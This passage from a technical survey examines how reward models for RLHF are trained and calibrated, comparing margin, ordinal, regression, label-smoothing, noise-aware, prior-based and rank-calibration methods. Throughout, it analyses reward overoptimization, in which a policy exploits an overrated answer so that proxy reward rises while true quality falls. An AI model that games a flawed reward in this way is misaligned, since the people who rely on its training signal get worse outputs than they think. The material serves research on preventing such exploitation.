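| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

The ordinal model came first in three of the six settings here and in four of six on RM-Bench. The order of the other three losses changed from row to row, though the scaled loss beat the margin loss in five of six. All runs used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two mean little. The tables leave out the ordinary loss, so they cannot show whether the grades help.

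A separate test with the Llama model does include the ordinary loss. The ordinal model ranked pairs clearly better, with 282 errors on RewardBench against 433 for the ordinary model. Its average score gap on misranked pairs was also 87% smaller, 0.50 instead of 3.83, which Afsharrad and colleagues present as better calibration. But the size of these gaps depends on the score scale, which the threshold penalty shrinks. Dividing the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would produce the same 87% reduction without making the model any harder to exploit. Judging calibration would also require the size of the gaps on correctly ranked pairs, or a comparison of predicted and actual win rates.

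In another test, they froze models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, then fitted thresholds to their reward gaps. On 448 test pairs, the margin model predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time and the ordinal model 29.7%. This may not show that margins fail to teach the preference strength they encode, because the fitting step probably went wrong. In Wang and colleagues' ratings, 22% of pairs average to zero, so if the test pairs are similar, answering "about equal" every time would beat all three refitted models. The paper's introduction also reports 85% accuracy within one grade on held-out data, but its table for the 448 pairs gives 72.5%.

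The most useful result for noisy ratings comes from deliberately corrupted labels. Shifting grades by one step, even for all pairs, left average RewardBench accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%, against 84.3% with clean labels. The thresholds can adjust for an annotator who is consistently generous or harsh, which a preset margin cannot do. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones also did no visible harm. The experiments did not test a policy trained on the reward model's scores.

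### Fixing the scale with ratings of single responses

Regression takes its score scale from ratings of individual responses. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the model is trained to minimize the squared difference between its score and the rating. The loss is lowest when the score equals the average rating, which is finite even if all annotators agree and the model fits the data perfectly. The ratings also fix the offset, so a 4 means the same on every prompt.

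Regression on ratings loses finer distinctions between responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, Wang and colleagues' annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, but a perfect regression model would give both the same score. A rating point also doesn't correspond to any particular preference rate, so a developer who wants calibrated preferences from a regression model has to fit a conversion from score differences to preference probabilities.

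On RewardBench, the 70-billion-parameter regression model reached 93.0%, about level with the best directly trained pairwise model at 92.7%. Continuing its training with the scaled pairwise loss raised this to 93.7%. The gain came from the new comparisons, because continuing with pairs derived from the old ratings gave only 92.9%. However, the further training and the weight extrapolation moved scores out of the 0-to-4 range, to as low as −33.5. The opposite order, with pairwise training first, gave only 92.2%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the pairwise model's scores being far outside the 0-to-4 range when regression training began.

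Zhang and colleagues instead train both objectives at once, using two linear heads on one language model. The first head learns from chosen and rejected responses through the ordinary pairwise loss, and the second predicts ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. One of their lemmas links the two objectives through the slope of the sigmoid. Because that slope never exceeds 1/4, a score gap that is off by 0.4 from its true Bradley–Terry value puts the predicted preference rate off by at most 10 percentage points. Small regression errors therefore guarantee good calibration only when the ratings are on the Bradley–Terry scale, and ratings from 0 to 4 are not.

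Their experiments measure gold reward during optimization. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the whole Unified-Feedback collection. In one setting, the proxies were trained on 20,000 Unified-Feedback pairs plus ratings from HelpSteer2. When PPO optimized against the ordinary pairwise proxy, gold reward rose slowly and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. With the jointly trained model, gold reward rose throughout. Under best-of-N with N up to 405, gold reward fell as N grew for the ordinary Gemma-based proxy and rose for the joint model.

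In a second setting, the proxies were trained on Skywork pairs, so the policy's prompts came from a different distribution than the proxies' training data. The joint model again did best. The ordinary proxy built on the larger Mistral model showed no clear overoptimization in this setting, so the joint model's advantage does not always come from preventing collapse.

Using only the pairwise head worked about as well as averaging both heads. Nothing fixes that head's scale, since its weights are free to grow, and best-of-N ignores scale anyway. The ratings must therefore have helped by changing the hidden states the two heads share, which changed the ranking. Training the two kinds of model separately and averaging their scores did worse under best-of-N than the ordinary proxy alone. Zhang and colleagues describe the PPO results by stage of training, not at equal KL divergence, so a difference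 in scale could explain some of the PPO gain, but not the best-of-N gain.

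## Label smoothing and soft preference labels

When the same response wins every comparison, the gap has no stopping point under either the ordinary loss or a margin term. Label smoothing provides one. It trains the model towards a preference probability of 1 − ε for the winner instead of 1:

loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(Δr) − ε · log σ(−Δr).

### The best gap under smoothed labels

Suppose people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p. The label for y₁ is 1 − ε when it wins and ε when it loses, and the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the average label:

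σ(Δr) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

If y₁ always wins, the best gap is log((1 − ε)/ε). These are the best gaps for other win rates:

| True win rate | No smoothing | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.77 | 2.11 |
| 100% | none | 2.94 | 2.20 |

With smoothing, the best reward scale is therefore finite even for separable data. Smoothing also makes the model underconfident on pairs where there is real disagreement. At ε = 0.1 and β = 1, a policy multiplies the odds of the better response in the 75% pair by 2.3 instead of 3.

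The gap shrinks by 20% for the 55% pair and by 54% for the 99% pair, so a single temperature cannot undo the shrinkage. A developer who knows ε can recover the win rate as (σ(Δr) − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which converts a gap of 0.85 back to 75%. For gaps above the cap, this formula gives win rates above 100%.

Because log σ(−Δr) = log σ(Δr) − Δr, the smoothed loss also equals

−log σ(Δr) + ε · Δr.

The added term pulls the two scores together with constant strength ε, while the ordinary loss pushes them apart with strength σ(−Δr), which decreases as the gap widens. The two strengths are equal at the cap.

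Label smoothing caps the reward gap only between responses that the training data compares. Suppose A always beats B and B always beats C, but nobody has compared A with C. At ε = 0.1, each compared pair settles at a gap of 2.20, so A scores 4.39 higher than C. A policy can also write responses that appear in no training pair, and their gaps can be larger still. If the reward head is linear and a new response differs from an ordinary one in the same feature direction as a training pair but by three times as much, it scores 6.59 higher. At β = 1, its odds relative to the ordinary response grow by a factor of 729, compared with 9 for the training pair.

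### Smoothing compared with a model of annotator error

Smoothing does not correct unreliable labels, though developers often cite them to justify it. If annotators pick the wrong response by accident at a rate ε, the data favor y₁ at a rate of (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The ordinary loss fits that rate, so random errors shrink the optimal gap exactly as smoothing does, and smoothing such data shrinks it again. With 10% errors and ε = 0.1, the gap for a true 75% preference falls to 0.66.

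A noise-aware likelihood corrects for the errors by including them in the model:

loss = −log[(1 − ε) · σ(Δr) + ε · σ(−Δr)].

If the annotators' actual error rate is ε, this loss is lowest at the true gap, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the recorded win rate is 75% and ε = 0.1. The noise-aware loss then gives a gap of 1.47, because it treats some of the recorded defeats as annotator errors, whereas the ordinary loss gives 1.10 and smoothing gives 0.85. The noise-aware loss also doesn't cap the gap, so if the same response always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

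The two approaches also treat pairs that the model gets wrong differently. The table shows how strongly each loss widens the gap at ε = 0.1, with negative numbers for a pull in the other direction:

| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Ordinary | Smoothed | Noise-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

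When the model's scores strongly contradict a label, the noise-aware loss gives that label almost no weight, because a labeling error is the more likely explanation. For the same pair, label smoothing gives a gradient almost as large as the ordinary loss does. It mainly changes training on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

### Finding the doubtful labels

This noise-aware loss assumes the same error rate for every pair, although some pairs are much harder to judge than others. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried traditional methods for noisy labels in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They judged these methods unsuitable for preferences because of this difference in difficulty, so they tried to identify the doubtful pairs instead.

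*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II: Reward Modeling* trained ten reward models with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's 170,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogues. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63% of these comparisons. Each model trained on the same pairs in a different random order. The paper defines a pair's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged across the ten models. This average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, which means the models on average favored the rejected response even though they had trained on the opposite label.

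Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs and compared its labels with the originals in groups of 500 pairs sorted by strength. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 95.6% of those with the highest. Its labels provide a check from outside the training data, which is useful because ten models trained on the same data share many errors and their agreement alone is weak evidence.

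Next, they split the training pairs into ten equal groups by strength, trained a new reward model on each, and tested changes to the labels and the loss:

| Training pairs by strength | Reward model trained on them alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing | Flipping the labels; smoothing also reduced the harm |
| 20% to 40% | About 50% accuracy | A margin term, slightly; smoothing did almost nothing |
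| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best group | Smoothing; a margin term alone added little, and both together helped most |

The formula for the smoothed optimum explains some of this. Smoothing hardly changes the target when the gap is near zero, so it should make little difference to ambiguous pairs. On the strongest pairs, the ordinary training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the validation loss rose. A smoothed loss cannot fall to zero (its minimum is 0.33 at ε = 0.1), and Wang and colleagues believe this keeps the model from relying on superficial patterns. On wrongly labeled pairs, smoothing with ε below one half limits the model's confidence in the wrong answer but does not reverse the preference, whereas flipping the label does.

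Their margin term was the pair's estimated preference strength. Their printed formula puts it outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, so they presumably subtracted it from the gap. If they did so in the smoothed loss too, the best gap for a consistently labeled pair is m + log((1 − ε)/ε). The margin then permanently raises the target for stronger preferences, whereas without smoothing it would matter only early in training on such pairs. This lasting effect may be why the combination did best.

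They then trained on all the data with the ordinary loss and four variants of it: flipped labels, a margin term, both, and a margin term with smoothing for the pairs of negative strength. The ordinary loss and the margin term alone scored highest on the original validation labels, but declined after about 4,500 steps. Their scores fluctuated on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where both sets of labels agreed. The three variants that flipped or smoothed doubtful labels were stable on all three sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary loss and the margin term alone had fitted the noise in the original labels.

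Flipping labels doesn't restrain the scores the way smoothing does. With the weakest 10% of labels flipped, the predicted probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 after about 5,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for the original labels. This is expected because pairs whose labels were flipped to match the models' own votes are easier to order correctly, and score gaps grow fastest on data that a model can order.

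### Training policies without a KL penalty

Wang and colleagues ran PPO against these reward models without a KL penalty, to make the differences between them easier to see. With the ordinary and margin-only models, KL divergence and the perplexity of the policy's text (a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model) rose sharply late in training and fluctuated. With the three denoised models, KL divergence rose steadily and perplexity stayed stable.

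GPT-4 Turbo judged the policies on 100 helpfulness prompts and 100 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The four new reward models produced clearly better policies than the ordinary one on the harmful prompts and slightly better ones on the helpful prompts. The policies were compared after a fixed number of training steps, not at equal KL divergence, so those trained against the denoised models may have done better partly because they had changed less during training. The experiment had no gold reward to track during training. The margin-only model also produced better policies than the ordinary model, although its KL divergence was just as unstable, so judged quality could improve without greater stability.

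The same paper also found that the reward model distinguished less and less between the policy's responses as PPO changed the policy. Wang and colleagues' remedy, MetaRM, first adjusts the reward model's weights to widen the gaps between its scores for responses sampled from the current policy. It then computes the gradient of the ordinary loss on the original preference pairs at the adjusted weights, and uses it to update the original weights. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one from ordinary PPO on 65% of helpfulness prompts and the ordinary one on 5%. Small gaps between unfamiliar responses may limit exploitation, but Razin and colleagues showed that they also slow the policy's training.

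### Smoothing the answer of a generative reward model

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses and names the better one by producing the token "A" or "B". Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, smoothed these label tokens, giving the correct one a target of 0.9 and the other 0.1. If Z_A and Z_B are the model's raw outputs (logits) for the two tokens, the smoothed loss is

−log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + ε · (Z_A − Z_B).

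This is the smoothed pairwise loss with the logit gap in place of Δr, so the cap of 2.20 applies to the logit gap on training pairs. But the model reads both responses together, so Z_A and Z_B are not separate scores for each. To score one response for PPO, GRAM compares it with a reference, the policy's most likely answer to the same prompt. The reward is the probability that the response beats this reference, averaged over both orders of presentation. It lies between 0 and 1 whether or not the labels are smoothed.

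GRAM also has an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to write pairs of responses without any preference labels. Its developers tested smoothing alone as a separate baseline, with two Llama models and 400,000 labeled pairs from Unified-Feedback. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Base model | Test | Ordinary | Smoothing only | GRAM (both stages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Unified-Feedback | 66.8 | 67.9 | 70.4 |
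| 8 billion | RewardBench | 80.0 | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| 8 billion | HHH-Alignment | 80.3 | 79.5 | 85.4 |
| 3 billion | Unified-Feedback | 65.3 | 66.2 | 70.6 |
| 3 billion | RewardBench | 78.8 | 79.0 | 83.6 |
| 3 billion | HHH-Alignment | 77.2 | 78.1 | 81.9 |

Smoothing alone changed accuracy by about a point or less, and in one case lowered it. These rows do not show that it has a large effect by itself, although Wang and colleagues call it critical to training their models. GRAM's lead over the smoothed baseline must come from the first stage or from combining that stage with smoothing.

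Smoothing made more difference to the policy. After PPO against the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 5.80% with the ordinary generative model, 7.94% with smoothing and 11.12% with GRAM. The gain from smoothing equals about 17 of the 805 prompts. Freezing the model's embedding layer, which does not cap the gap, gave 7.82%, so the gain from smoothing may reflect better generalization and have little to do with the cap.

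They also measured overoptimization with a separate gold model, trained on preferences from the AlpacaFarm dataset. Under best-of-N with N up to 244, gold reward fell beyond a KL divergence of about 3 nats for the baseline reward models but not for GRAM. Under PPO, it fell early for the baselines and kept rising for GRAM. These comparisons favor the full GRAM method but do not isolate the effect of label smoothing. The PPO runs also standardized the rewards, which removes most differences in scale.

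### Why rare comparisons produce extreme scores

Uniform smoothing treats a pair the same whether it has many labels or only one. Zhu and colleagues attribute both overfitting and overoptimization to scarce evidence. In their example, the policy chooses among three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first response wins that single comparison with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. Whichever response wins, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its lead over the other is infinite. In the 27% of cases where the third response wins, a policy that maximizes the estimated reward therefore chooses a response with a true reward of 0.

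They prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a problem of this kind in which the reward model's expected loss on new data is arbitrarily large with probability at least 9%. The 9% comes from multiplying the chance that the data contains exactly one comparison of the first and third responses, about 37%, by the 27% chance that this comparison gives the wrong result.

Early stopping helps in this setting. If all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent gives each response a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. The first response has about 462 more wins than losses against the second, whereas the third can have at most one more win than losses. Scores that have hardly moved cannot be extreme, which may be why developers often train reward models for only one pass over the data.

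Iterative Data Smoothing is meant to allow longer training. After each pass over the data, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − γ) · old label + γ · σ(Δr).

Zhu and colleagues, who write β for γ, set it to 0.7 in their experiments with language models. If the model predicts 75% for the recorded winner after the first pass, the label falls from 1 to 0.825. If it predicts 25%, the label falls to 0.475, which flips the preference slightly toward the recorded loser.

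In theory, when the data has many comparisons of a pair, the gap reaches its proper size before the label drifts far, but with few comparisons the label drifts towards one half before the gap can grow. Zhu and colleagues prove that the process can settle only at a gap of 0 and a label of one half. Run for long enough, the method therefore erases what the model has learned, so it helps only if training stops in time. Their error bound guarantees a prediction within 2 percentage points of a 73% win rate if γ times the number of passes is 0.01 and the model learns the pair at least 2,000 times as fast as its label drifts. The language-model experiments use γ = 0.7, for which the bound exceeds 100 points after a single pass, so it does not cover them.

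Preference datasets also rarely contain repeated comparisons of the same pair, and the equations behave differently when one response has won every time. Label and prediction can then meet at any value. Starting from a gap of 0 and a label of 1, the equations imply that the gap settles where

Δr = κ · σ(−Δr),

with κ as the speed of learning divided by the speed of label drift. This is the same condition as for a penalty on squared scores, with 2/κ in place of λ. A pair that the model learns slowly (κ = 0.1) stops at a gap of 0.05, and one that it learns quickly (κ = 100) at 3.36. The method thus still keeps poorly supported gaps small, and unlike uniform smoothing, it gives each pair its own limit.

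Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to relabel Anthropic's dialogues, then trained proxies with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on the new labels. Proxies trained with the ordinary loss began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while test loss kept falling for those trained with Iterative Data Smoothing. They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO against the best checkpoint of each proxy. Gold reward fell after a few thousand steps with the ordinary proxy but kept rising with the smoothed one.

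This experiment comes closest to a direct test of exploitability among the smoothing experiments here. But it reports results by training step rather than by KL divergence, so softer labels may have helped partly by shrinking the rewards and slowing the policy down. The paper does plot gold reward against KL divergence in a simulation with 10 and 20 possible responses, where only the smoothed model led to the best response at large KL divergences. That simulation used one random seed, and the paper notes that the outcome depends heavily on the sample.

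Their theory accounts for errors due to chance, and they acknowledge that systematic bias may contribute too. If annotators consistently favor long answers, the data contains plenty of evidence for the wrong scores, and the method would learn this bias as a well-supported preference.

### A prior that keeps the gap finite

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, limit the gap with a prior belief about preference rates. (Hong also led the work on the sum-to-zero penalty.) Their reward model first reads N example comparisons, which show the kind of preference to apply. For each response it then produces a utility u and a confidence s. The predicted win rate is μ = σ(Δu), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The confidences determine a concentration

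τ = log(1 + e^(s₁)) + log(1 + e^(s₂)) + 1.

μ and τ define a Beta distribution over win rates, which has mean μ and narrows as τ grows. The loss is the average of −log z, where z is a win rate drawn from this distribution, plus λ/N times the distribution's KL divergence from a uniform prior.

Hong and colleagues prove that if the model could choose μ and τ freely for a single labeled pair, the loss would have exactly one minimum:

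μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ), τ = 2 + N/λ.

The best utility gap is therefore log(1 + N/λ). At λ = 0.1 it is 2.40 with one example and 4.39 with eight.

The same argument covers a pair that people prefer at a rate p. The best μ is then (p + λ/N) / (1 + 2λ/N), which is exactly the optimum of label smoothing with

ε = (λ/N) / (1 + 2λ/N).

With λ = 1 and N = 8, ε is 0.1 and the cap is 2.20. The prior therefore gives the same best gap as label smoothing that weakens as the model sees more examples. The two losses reach that gap differently, because the pull from the prior grows without limit as μ approaches 1, while the pull from smoothing stays constant.

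The prior made the model follow its examples more accurately. Hong and colleagues reversed a varying share of the examples and measured how closely the model's choices on new pairs tracked that share. With 32 examples, the average mismatch was 0.26 for the ordinary loss, 0.25 for the new loss without the prior, and 0.10 for the new loss with the prior.

### Does a finite gap guarantee anything about the policy?

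Hong and colleagues write that their theorem "theoretically guarantees prevention of reward model over-optimization", by which they mean predicted preference rates that approach 100% during reward-model training. The theorem does rule that out as the best outcome on a training pair. It does not bound the scores of responses outside the training data or show that the highest-scoring ones are good. In the five-output example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, enough optimization leads to the worst of the rare outputs even though all scores lie between 0 and 1.

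The theorem does not even cover the reward that the policy receives. For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues multiply the two outputs:

R = log(1 + e^s) · u.

They describe this as a heuristic. The loss determines only the difference between the two utilities and the sum of the two confidence terms. With λ = 0.1 and N = 8, the loss is lowest when the difference is 4.39 and the sum is 81. Utilities of −1 and −5.39 with confidence terms of 70 and 11 meet both conditions, but they give the preferred response a reward of −70 and the rejected one about −59. A model with the lowest possible loss can therefore still give the rejected response the higher reward. Adding a constant to every score does no harm in an ordinary reward model, but here the constant is multiplied by a different confidence for each response, which can change their ranking.

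Hong and colleagues ran the policy experiment on math problems, because a program can check the answers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective would stop it from settling on the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 37.2% to 53.8% with their reward model at λ = 0.1, to 51.4% with an ordinary reward model, and to 50.4% with the answer checker itself as the reward. Their model reached 50.2% at λ = 0.5, a stronger prior that allows only smaller score gaps.

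The lead over the ordinary reward model is 12 problems, and the ordinary model had a different base and twice as many parameters. Checked accuracy is a sound gold reward, but a single figure for each policy cannot show whether accuracy peaked and then fell.

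## Calibration of reward models and temperature scaling

Label smoothing and priors limit the score gaps while the reward model trains. A developer can instead correct the gaps after training, using comparisons the model has not seen to check its predicted preference rates. The goal is preference calibration, which means that responses given a 75% chance of winning should win 75% of the time. A separate line of work calibrates the confidence that a language model states in its own answers. For example, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this by changing the reward in PPO.

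### Measuring and correcting the mismatch

A pair's confidence is σ(|Δr|), the predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins, so it lies between 50% and 100%. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort held-out pairs into bins of similar confidence. In each bin b they compare the average confidence with the share of pairs that the higher-scored response really won. They then average the differences, giving each bin weight according to its number of pairs n_b:

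ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |win share_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out pairs, with gaps of only three sizes:

| Score gap | Pairs | Won by the higher-scored response | Predicted | Predicted after dividing gaps by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 248 (62%) | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 292 (73%) | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 200 | 176 (88%) | 98.2% | 88.1% |

The model is overconfident in every bin, and the ECE is 0.4 × 11.1 + 0.4 × 15.1 + 0.2 × 10.2 = 12.5 percentage points. Temperature scaling divides all score gaps by a number T, chosen to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on the held-out pairs. Here the best T is 2.01, which lowers the average loss from 0.644 to 0.572 and the ECE to about 0.1 points, while accuracy stays at 71.6%. The pairs must be held out because there is no best T for training pairs that the model orders perfectly.

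Platt scaling fits two numbers, where temperature scaling fits one, and predicts σ(a·|Δr| + b). The slope a corresponds to 1/T. The intercept b allows predictions far from 50% for two responses with almost equal scores, which can improve the fit. But no set of scores can reproduce a nonzero b. Suppose b is 0.3 and response A scores above B, which scores above C. The formula adds 0.3 to the gap between A and B and to the gap between B and C, so the gap between A and C should grow by 0.6, but the formula adds only 0.3. A policy trained on the scores can therefore benefit only from a.

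A reward model can have a low ECE without being useful. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts 50% for every pair and its random guesses are right half the time, so its ECE is zero.

### Measured calibration

The case for calibrating rewards goes back to Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). If score gaps match preference rates, a policy's training reward predicts how often people will prefer its responses to a reference model's. Anthropic's researchers found their preference models well calibrated, though slightly less so when the training data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. They limited the conclusion to responses similar to the training data, with scores in the range they had checked, and overoptimization pushes a policy outside both limits.

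In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 186,000 responses from real conversations between users and chatbots, without any preference pairs. A language model read each user's next message and graded the user's satisfaction from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model predicts the probabilities that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is the expected grade, which is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so the scores of two responses can differ by at most 3.

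To test calibration, Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on half of RM-Bench's normal pairs and computed the ECE on the other half. It was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM.

The raw gaps were far from calibrated in the Bradley–Terry sense. About half were below 0.2, which σ converts to a predicted win rate of 50% to 55%. The model was right on 87% of the other half and on 77% or 78% of all pairs, depending on its size, so it must have been right on nearly 70% of the pairs with small gaps. The low ECE therefore describes the scores combined with the fitted curve, not the raw gaps alone. All the data came from one benchmark, so the result does not show whether the same curve would fit other prompts or a trained policy's responses.

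Peng and colleagues also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 single responses that users had received well or badly. Their model separated the two groups much better than reward models trained with the pairwise loss. This tests the offsets between prompts, which the pairwise loss does not determine and which do not affect the ideal KL-penalized policy.

They trained the policy with online DPO, sampling eight responses per prompt and pairing the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. The starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged 58.1 on six benchmarks. Training raised the average to 62.6 with their reward model and 60.4 with ArmoRM. This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so calibration cannot explain the difference. They did not run reinforcement learning because they considered it too resource-intensive and too hard to stabilize.

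### Why one temperature is not enough

Dividing every score gap by T does not change any ranking or best-of-N choice, and under a KL penalty it is equivalent to multiplying β by T. In the worked case, a policy trained on the corrected scores at β = 1 would match one trained on the original scores at β = 2. Lowering ECE this way cannot by itself make a reward model harder to exploit.

A model can even have a low ECE before any correction and still be easy to exploit. In the earlier three-answer example, the proxy scores the plain and good answers correctly but gives the bad one, 1% of the starting policy's output, a 4 instead of a −2. Suppose people choose between answers at the rates the gold scores imply, and a developer tests calibration on random pairs from the starting policy. In 82% of pairs the two answers are of the same kind, and the proxy correctly predicts 50%. Another 16% compare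 a plain answer with a good one, and the proxy is right there too. Only 2% compare the bad answer with a different one. In those pairs the proxy is badly wrong, giving the bad answer a 98% chance of beating the plain one when people choose it 12% of the time.

The ECE is 1.7%, yet training at β = 1 lowers the mean gold reward from 0.07 to −0.50. The trained policy gives the bad answer about a third of the time, so 44% of random pairs from this policy compare the bad answer with a different one. The ECE over all random pairs from the trained policy is 38%.

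Fitting a temperature on the original pairs would prevent the damage at β = 1, but only by flattening the scores so much that the policy hardly moves and the gold reward stays at 0.07. The 2% of bad pairs push the best T up to about 15 because the Bradley–Terry loss penalizes confident errors so heavily. Lowering β to get some improvement out of training would then bring back the original problem.

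### Calibration after the policy has moved

The ECE in this example rises because the policy produces more of the responses that the reward model scores wrongly. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) measured the ECE of reward models under artificial shifts, in which the prompts, the responses or both differ from the training data. A shift caused by optimization is likely to be more severe, since the policy moves towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

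*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures calibration during reinforcement learning. The reward is a judge's probability that an answer is correct, so the target is correctness, not preference. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key that the judge had not seen. Their judge had an ECE of 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a judge with the same base model that used ordinary softmax probabilities. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.077, compared with 0.106 for the softmax judge.

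The gap between reward and true accuracy also stayed flat over training. The better judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's accuracy, and answers grew longer without receiving more reward. But the softmax judge also under-rewarded correct answers, by about twice as much as the better judge did. Since neither judge over-rewarded the policy, we cannot conclude from this comparison that better calibration prevents exploitation. Better calibration also improved the policy less than one might hope, because on some groups of questions both judges gave the policy almost no usable signal.

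Another option is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a distribution shift, because the preference data come from the starting policy while the reward model scores responses from the current one. The method retrains the reward model every few policy updates and gives more weight to training responses that the current policy is more likely to produce. It beat the baselines on summarization and chatbot tasks.

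In the three-answer example, the bad answer is 32 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting one. A training comparison that includes it would therefore count for much more, and the retrained model could learn to rank it last, which rescaling cannot do. This works only if the original data contain such a comparison and the developer knows how probable each training response was under the starting policy.

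### Different corrections for different prompts

Errors on different kinds of prompts can also cancel out in a single ECE. Suppose a reward model gives every math and chat pair a gap of 1.10, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 75%. The higher-scored response wins 60% of the math pairs and 90% of the chat pairs. If there are equally many of each, the overall win rate is 75%, so the pooled ECE is zero and the best single temperature is 1.

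Separate temperatures would set the gap to 0.41 on math (T = 2.7) and 2.20 on chat (T = 0.5). Unlike a single temperature, they change how much gold reward the policy can gain at a given KL divergence. Suppose there is one prompt of each kind, each with two equally likely responses, and the gold gaps are 0.41 and 2.20. Training on the original scores at β = 1 moves both prompts from 50/50 to 75/25, which raises expected gold reward by a total of 0.65 at a total KL divergence of 0.26 nats. With the corrected scores and β adjusted to give the same total KL divergence, the gain is 0.77, because the policy changes more on the chat prompt, where the gold gap is larger.

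Calibration by group can raise gold reward at equal KL divergence if the developer can identify the groups and has enough held-out pairs in each. It doesn't help with errors within a group, such as an inflated score for one bad answer.

### Rank calibration

The method of Balashankar and colleagues puts every prompt on the same scale without any further human labels. It uses rank calibration, with ties counted as half:

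C(x, y) = share of the starting policy's responses to x that score lower + half the share that score the same.

The new reward lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the order of the responses. It stays the same under any increasing transform of the original scores, including a change of scale. If no two responses tie, the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt.

C(x, y) is the probability, as judged by the reward model, that y beats a random response from the starting policy. C is chosen as the reward because a policy's average C is its win rate against the starting policy. KL-penalized training with C as the reward therefore maximizes that win rate minus β times the KL divergence. Because the rewards are evenly spread on every prompt, how far the ideal policy moves depends only on β. At β = 0.1, for example, it moves 1.30 nats on every prompt, whichever reward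 model supplied the ranking.

Rank calibration differs from preference calibration. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, their ranks are 0.25 and 0.75 whether people prefer the better one 55% or 95% of the time. Rank calibration removes differences in scale that come from the reward model's training, but it also removes those that reflect how strongly people agree. In the math and chat example, it would leave both prompts with the same gap, as the original scores did.

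Replacing scores with their ranks compresses isolated high scores. In the three-answer example, the ranks are 0.45 for the plain answer, 0.945 for the good one and 0.995 for the bad one. The bad answer's lead over the good one is therefore about a tenth of the good one's lead over the plain one, whereas in the original scores it was three times as large as the good one's lead. Training on the ranks with β at about 0.175 gives a KL divergence of 0.91 nats and a mean gold reward of 0.40. At the same KL divergence, the original scores gave −0.50 and the capped scores −0.20. The bad answer still ranks first, however, so training with a low enough β still favours it.

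Balashankar and colleagues argue that reward models are typically miscalibrated. They scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and plotted the scores against their ranks. For most prompts, the points lay well off the straight line, by amounts that differed between prompts. Bradley–Terry scores have no reason to lie on that line, so the plot is not evidence that the preference rates are wrong. It does support the claim that the distribution of scores varies between prompts, which a single temperature cannot correct.

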